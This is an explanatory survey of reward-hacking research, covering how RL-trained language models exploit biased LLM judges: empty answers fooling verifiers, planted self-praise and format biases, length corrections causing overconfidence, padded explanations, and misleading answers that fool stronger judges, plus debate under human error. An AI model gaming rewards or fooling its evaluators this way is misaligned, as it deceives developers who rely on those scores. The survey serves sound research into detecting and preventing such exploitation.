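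Averaging win probabilities across the two orders creates a different incentive, even when the position bonus and penalty are equal. Suppose the policy's answer is clearly worse than its opponent's, with log-odds of −2. A judge with no position effect gives it a 12% chance of winning. If the answer is so hard to compare that the judge relies on position, with b = 3, it has a 73% chance in one order and 1% in the other, or 37% on average. A policy that usually loses would therefore benefit from making its answers hard to compare. Averaging the log-odds instead removes this incentive, because the bonus and penalty cancel.

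Position effects vary with what the judge is reading, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes them as dependent on the task. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average preference for the first answer was +0.20 on relevance and +0.06 on naturalness. By language, it was +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but only +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. A policy can do little to exploit these differences, because the user usually picks the language and the developer picks the criteria. Differences that depend on style would be easier to exploit, but figures from a fixed set of answers can't show whether a policy would find them.

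### Exposure and the first loophole

The reweighting formula describes the end of training, but not which bias the policy finds first. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed to predict this from what they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

This is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern can expect to collect per step when training starts.

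A small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one and decided whether they matched. A separate rule-based checker recorded the judge's mistakes but did not affect the reward. The patterns were 14 kinds of answers without content, which some judges accept anyway.

Before seeding, only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the policy fit any of the patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once.

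The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four combined four judges with hard or easy problems and the three starting policies, nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three used unseeded policies. Each run had 300 steps of 256 answers. A pattern counted as exploited once wrongly accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

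In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

Six further runs each had only two seeded patterns, one that the starting policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In one run, the policy initially wrote the first pattern in 2.13% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, giving an exposure of 3.3. The second pattern appeared in only 0.59% of answers but was accepted 90% of the time, giving an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the more common pattern first, at step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and Lyu and colleagues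 had recorded these predictions before training.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate and was exploited in one of three. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while its base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Honest answers rarely look like these patterns, so testing accuracy on honest answers reveals little about how a judge handles them.

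All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains much of this, because it scores each answer by how far its reward is from the average for that prompt, divided by the spread of the rewards. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer scores 2.5. If it accepts seven, each scores only 0.35. On hard prompts, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to get a reward. On easy prompts, most honest answers get one too, and patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

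Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In five of the main and two-pattern runs, a different pattern spread later, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the earlier one. This agrees with the formula, in which a pattern's starting share affects how soon it spreads, but the pattern with the highest reward eventually dominates if the KL penalty is weak enough. These runs had no KL penalty.

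The evidence comes from one small policy and 14 known patterns. The 12 main runs that showed exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models. A larger policy might find a pattern that nobody has listed. Newer judges are harder to fool but can still be fooled. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, rejected nearly all of the patterns but accepted one on 85% of problems.

Symmetrization reduces the risk of exploitation only if it makes the judge accept a pattern less often. If an empty answer fools the judge in both orders, swapping them doesn't help. If it works in only one order, it earns the reward half the time, which may be too rarely for the policy to learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced an error that rewarded wrong answers containing a certain word. When the word always earned the reward, the policy's accuracy collapsed, but when it worked only half the time,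 the policy did not exploit it. With correct rewards, the policy solved about 86% of these problems, so trying to solve them earned more reward than a trick that worked half the time. On hard problems, the same trick could still earn more.

### Planted biases in rubric-based training

Empty answers are an extreme case. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues studied milder preferences. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with a judge that scored each answer against a rubric. They added 0.5 to this score whenever another judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. Because they planted the bias, they could track the score with and without it.

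The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. The table's odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
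| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrase | – | Not exploited |
| Health | Format | – | Not exploited |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to accompany good answers, because training on quality then makes the feature more common too. Within each task, the order of the odds ratios matches the order of the onsets. With three biases per task, the probability of this happening by chance in both tasks is 1 in 36. But the ratios are noisy. The format bias had a ratio of 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features were too rare in those tasks, which would also mean low exposure.

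The format bias spread slowly even after the policy had found it, probably because the policy struggled to produce the format. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whereas in the other five runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. When the experimenters asked the original model for each feature directly, it produced the words, blessings and self-praise in 95% to 100% of attempts, but the format in only 66%.

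Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset earlier, from step 316 to 262 for the format and from step 133 to 70 for the rewarded words on health questions. But the format still took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30% at every bonus size.

Policies that learned to exploit a planted self-praise bias did worse on two benchmarks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, the scores were 33.3 without the bias and 23.7 with it. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored higher than the one trained without a bias, 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on that comparison would have picked the wrong policy.

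### Errors that nobody planted

Training can also magnify a judge's natural errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. Early in training, a panel of stronger models found that the judge was wrong on about 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and this share had risen by about 25 points by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. An audit of the weaker judge at the start would have missed much of its error on the answers the policy learned to produce.

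The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute the true reasons exactly, so they knew the true reward for every explanation. One faulty judge checked whether the cited features were enough to justify the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite about eight features when three were enough. The faulty reward reached 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.87.

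Random judging errors reduced the gains. A judge that checked only the final decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Errors that preserved the ranking of the explanations did no harm, and a language-model judge's errors were of this kind. In repeated experiments, the judge that ignored padding did damage every time, but the amount varied unpredictably.

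Checking a trained policy with a stronger judge helps only if that judge doesn't share the weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges that reason before they score. An 8-billion-parameter policy learned to write misleading answers that larger judges also rated highly, and it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Correcting for length doesn't prevent answers without content from winning either. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that a constant reply unrelated to the question could reach an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

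## What happens when one bias is removed and training continues

After a policy has exploited a judge's preference for length, correcting the judge for length and training again may lead the policy to exploit another feature that the judge overrates, if that feature is now the easiest way to increase reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names the problem after this shift from one bias to another.

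Substitution is possible because the features that judges overrate are correlated with quality and with one another. Long answers are often thorough and confident answers are often right, so reward models learn to score both highly. Length and confidence are also directly linked, because a model that is uncertain tends to hedge and elaborate. A length penalty lowers the reward for hedging, and Fein and colleagues found that many reward models already score hedged answers lower. Both effects push the policy to drop its hedges, even when it is uncertain.

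### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check how the policies differ in true quality and in irrelevant features that the correction doesn't target.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
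|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If a round of training improves the answers overall but also introduces a new bias, a developer who measures only quality won't notice the bias, and the next round may amplify it.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, or the feature may carry information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. A developer can tell these causes apart by training with the correction at several partial strengths. If some partial strength improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removes useful information at any strength.

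### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 short-answer factual questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the models also stated how likely their answers were to be correct.

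| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% with no penalty to 65% with the strongest penalty. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

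The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. It is less certain that substitution caused the damage. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in the gap between them comes from lost accuracy. The experimenters did not test whether the reward model gave the trained policy higher scores for sounding confident. They also measured confidence by asking the model for a number, which may not match how confident its ordinary answers sound. If the penalty had harmed factual answers in some other way, the results could look much the same. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

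It is hard to predict which feature a policy will exploit next. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty but a different reward model drifted toward overcautious refusals.

Correlations in existing answers are also a poor guide. In 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty would encourage sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its correct answers when a user objected under the three penalties, with no clear trend. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues (2026), whom the paper also cites, found the opposite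 link, with verbosity and sycophancy rising together when a policy exploited either one.

### Published length corrections under selection

A correction can also fail because the developer measures the bias across prompts, while the policy exploits it within each prompt. Suppose a reward model has no length preference among answers to the same prompt. On one prompt it gives 1 point each to answers of 100 and 200 tokens, and on another it gives 3 points each to answers of 300 and 400 tokens. A line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. If the developer subtracts this slope, the correction creates a preference for short answers, because the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one.

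Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested locally weighted regression and removing a length direction on five reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward, and the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen with the correction against those chosen without it.

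| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, regression | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, regression | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
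| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Across all prompts together, regression cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, it reversed the preference of all three Skywork models and strengthened the Allen AI model's existing preference for short answers. On grade-school math problems, it had the opposite effect and left all five reward models preferring longer answers. The accuracy of the answers the Allen AI model picked on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

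Removing the direction worked better on four of the five reward models, but on the fifth it gave the worst win rate in the table. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Most of the win rates are close to 50%, and length control is imperfect, so a change in the length of the chosen answers could account for part of the differences. The experiment also selected answers instead of training a model, and nobody measured confidence or other features of the chosen answers. The losses could therefore be either overcorrection or substitution.

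### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, substitution and overcorrection can produce identical scores on the audit distribution, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every audited answer. More thorough testing of the corrected judge on that distribution therefore can't be relied on to tell them apart.

An example with three features (length, confidence and accuracy) illustrates the proof. True quality is accuracy alone, but the judge's reward is the sum of all three. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the evaluator correctly finds that the judge gives one point per unit of length and subtracts that amount. The corrected reward is confidence plus accuracy.

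The starting policy's features may be correlated. If they follow a normal distribution, exponential reweighting moves each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes every other feature's average by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. The table assumes a β of 1 and measures features in standard deviations, so covariances equal correlations.

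| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Only the starting policy differs between rows. The judge, the correction and the audit set are the same, so every score computed from them is also the same. Adding more features or harder examples to the audit set would not help, because the missing information is about the policy.

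In the paper's version, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls when length is no longer rewarded. The definition counts any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, which is a strange label when the change reduces a bias. With the negative correlation used here, confidence rises instead, and the proof still works.

The argument applies only when the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do and β is known, an evaluator can give each answer the weight it would have after training and estimate the outcome directly. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces, since the sample may contain none of them.

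Despite the proof, an audit can still help a developer choose between reward models, though it can't guarantee that a correction worked. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained policies against ten reward models. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when they were used to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they were used to train a policy. Refinements to the benchmark, such as more answers per prompt, raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

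Many audits also miss changes in scale. If a correction halves every reward difference, each comparison keeps the same winner, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. Removing position bias can have the reverse effect. In the earlier example with a position term of 1.5, averaging win probabilities shrank the signal by about 40%. A judge that ignores order restores the full signal, which is like cutting β by about 40%, so the policy exploits every remaining bias more strongly. GRPO largely avoids this because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. For other training methods, developers should compare the spread of scores before and after a correction.

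### Testing the answers that the policy produces

The policy-induced distribution provides the missing information. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every other irrelevant feature in answers from the policies trained with and without the correction, then comparing the results. This almost follows from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes, but the theorem adds a list of what a developer has to measure.

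These requirements are hard to meet. The developer needs a measure of true quality that works on the new answers and does not share the judge's biases, and must list the irrelevant features in advance. Each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. The theorem applies to policies at the optimum of the training objective, which a short training run or a best-of-64 selection only approximates. It also covers only averages, so it would not detect a change that made half of the answers more confident and the other half less confident. Even when all the requirements hold, the result rules out substitution only among the listed features.

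None of the 30 published correction methods the paper surveys came with this evidence. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those failures come from the tests on the five reward models described above. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but their developers tracked either no other features or only length and refusals. For the remaining thirteen, no one had isolated the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. No one had measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment, for any of the 30. The missing evidence doesn't show that the methods fail, and most of them predate the standard the survey applies.

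### From shorter answers to longer ones

A stronger correction can also push the policy in the opposite direction along the same feature. Li, Li and colleagues showed this in *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) with a critic, a network trained to predict whether a solution to a math problem will turn out to be correct. Developers normally use a critic to stabilize training, but the experimenters froze this one and used its prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

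The critic was biased against length: among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, longer ones got lower scores (correlation −0.43). Li and colleagues estimated this effect separately for correct and incorrect solutions, so that the correction would not remove the real tendency of long solutions to be wrong more often. They then trained four policies with different strengths of correction. Strength here is the spread of the length adjustment among eight solutions to a problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

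| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy earned reward by shortening its solutions when there was no correction and by lengthening them under the strongest correction. Interpolating between the runs suggests that length would have stayed constant at a strength of about 20%, but the experimenters could learn this only by training. Each strength had one run, and the runs with stronger corrections lasted longer, so training time may explain part of the trend.

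Even the strongest setting applied no more than the full adjustment estimated from 12,046 existing solutions, all of them finished. By the end of training, 97% of the policy's solutions hit the length limit, so the policy had moved to answers unlike those used for the estimate. It also stated its answer about 68 times per solution, up from about 2. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the share of solutions that were correct, so a developer who compared only those two figures would have missed the problem.

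### The same gap in debate

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue over a claim too complex for a person to check, and narrow the argument to questions a person can answer. In a 2025 post, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, considers what happens if people get some of those questions systematically wrong. He starts by assuming that people err on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones.

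The fraction of questions that people answer wrongly depends on where the questions come from. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may steer arguments toward unusual questions, and if these all fall within that 1%, the human judge is wrong every time. The questions people normally meet correspond to the audit distribution, and those the debaters raise correspond to the policy-induced distribution. Developers can collect the debaters' questions by watching them debate, but they still have to find out how often people answer those questions wrongly.

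Irving proposes a rule that makes the defender of a claim allow for such errors. The opponent may overwrite the human answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of a specified distribution. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such set. The opponent can't write out such a large set, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overwrite the answer. Developers can sample questions to check that the copy doesn't overwrite answers too often. But the copy would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance.

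A commenter on the post points out that the rule may be too strict. Questions relevant to one narrow claim are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the opponent could overwrite every answer that matters, and the defender would lose even when the claim is true. It is also unclear how to choose ε when no one knows the right answers. Two methods are suggested in the discussion: estimating ε by giving teams of experts more time, or raising it until debates stop being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second method makes ε as large as practical but does not show that people's error rate is below it.

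### Remedies and the evidence for them

Repeated auditing means sampling new answers after each round of training and measuring the judge's bias on them again. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction on two or more unrelated starting models. In their GRPO experiment, such an audit would have revealed the problem if it had included questions like those in TriviaQA. They did not test whether several rounds of auditing and correction eventually remove the biases or keep shifting them.

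Correcting several features at once leaves the policy fewer features to exploit. For linear corrections to a fixed reward, removing two features together gives the same result as removing them one after the other, if the developer accounts for their correlation. But a judge that favors none of the listed features on the audit set may still favor one of them on the trained policy's answers. Joint correction can also remove useful information that the features share. One method in the survey brought the correlations with three features close to zero, but its developers did not check whether a policy then exploited a fourth.

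Another option is to limit how much the policy can gain from a bias. Li and colleagues replaced the critic's score with a reward of 1 if the length-corrected score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the policy gained nothing by raising the score further. In three runs of more than 300 steps, average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value, even though the length correction was stronger than in any of the four runs above. With the threshold but no length correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps. The combination did not reach the high peak of the strongest continuous reward. Across four benchmarks, one of the three policies scored 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on true labels and 40.0% for the starting policy.

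Even this reward became less accurate during training. At the start, the share of solutions it accepted was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, and by step 300 the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. The critic still ranked solutions about as well as before, but its threshold had become too lenient for the new answers.

Fresh trusted labels reduced this drift. When Li and colleagues used true labels for a random half of the solutions, the excess at step 300 was 1.3 points overall and 2.6 points on the half that the critic still scored. Accuracy on the four benchmarks was 41.3%, too close to the other results to show a benefit. Only one run used this mix of labels, and the task was one where a program could easily check every answer. Labels that people have to supply cost far more and may contain the same biases as the judge.

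A trusted-label gate's decision to apply a correction can go out of date as the policy changes. If the policy learns to drop padding and keep only useful detail, length becomes a better sign of quality than it was in the original audit. A developer who reuses the gate therefore needs new trusted labels on answers from the current policy, which can also show when to stop using the correction.
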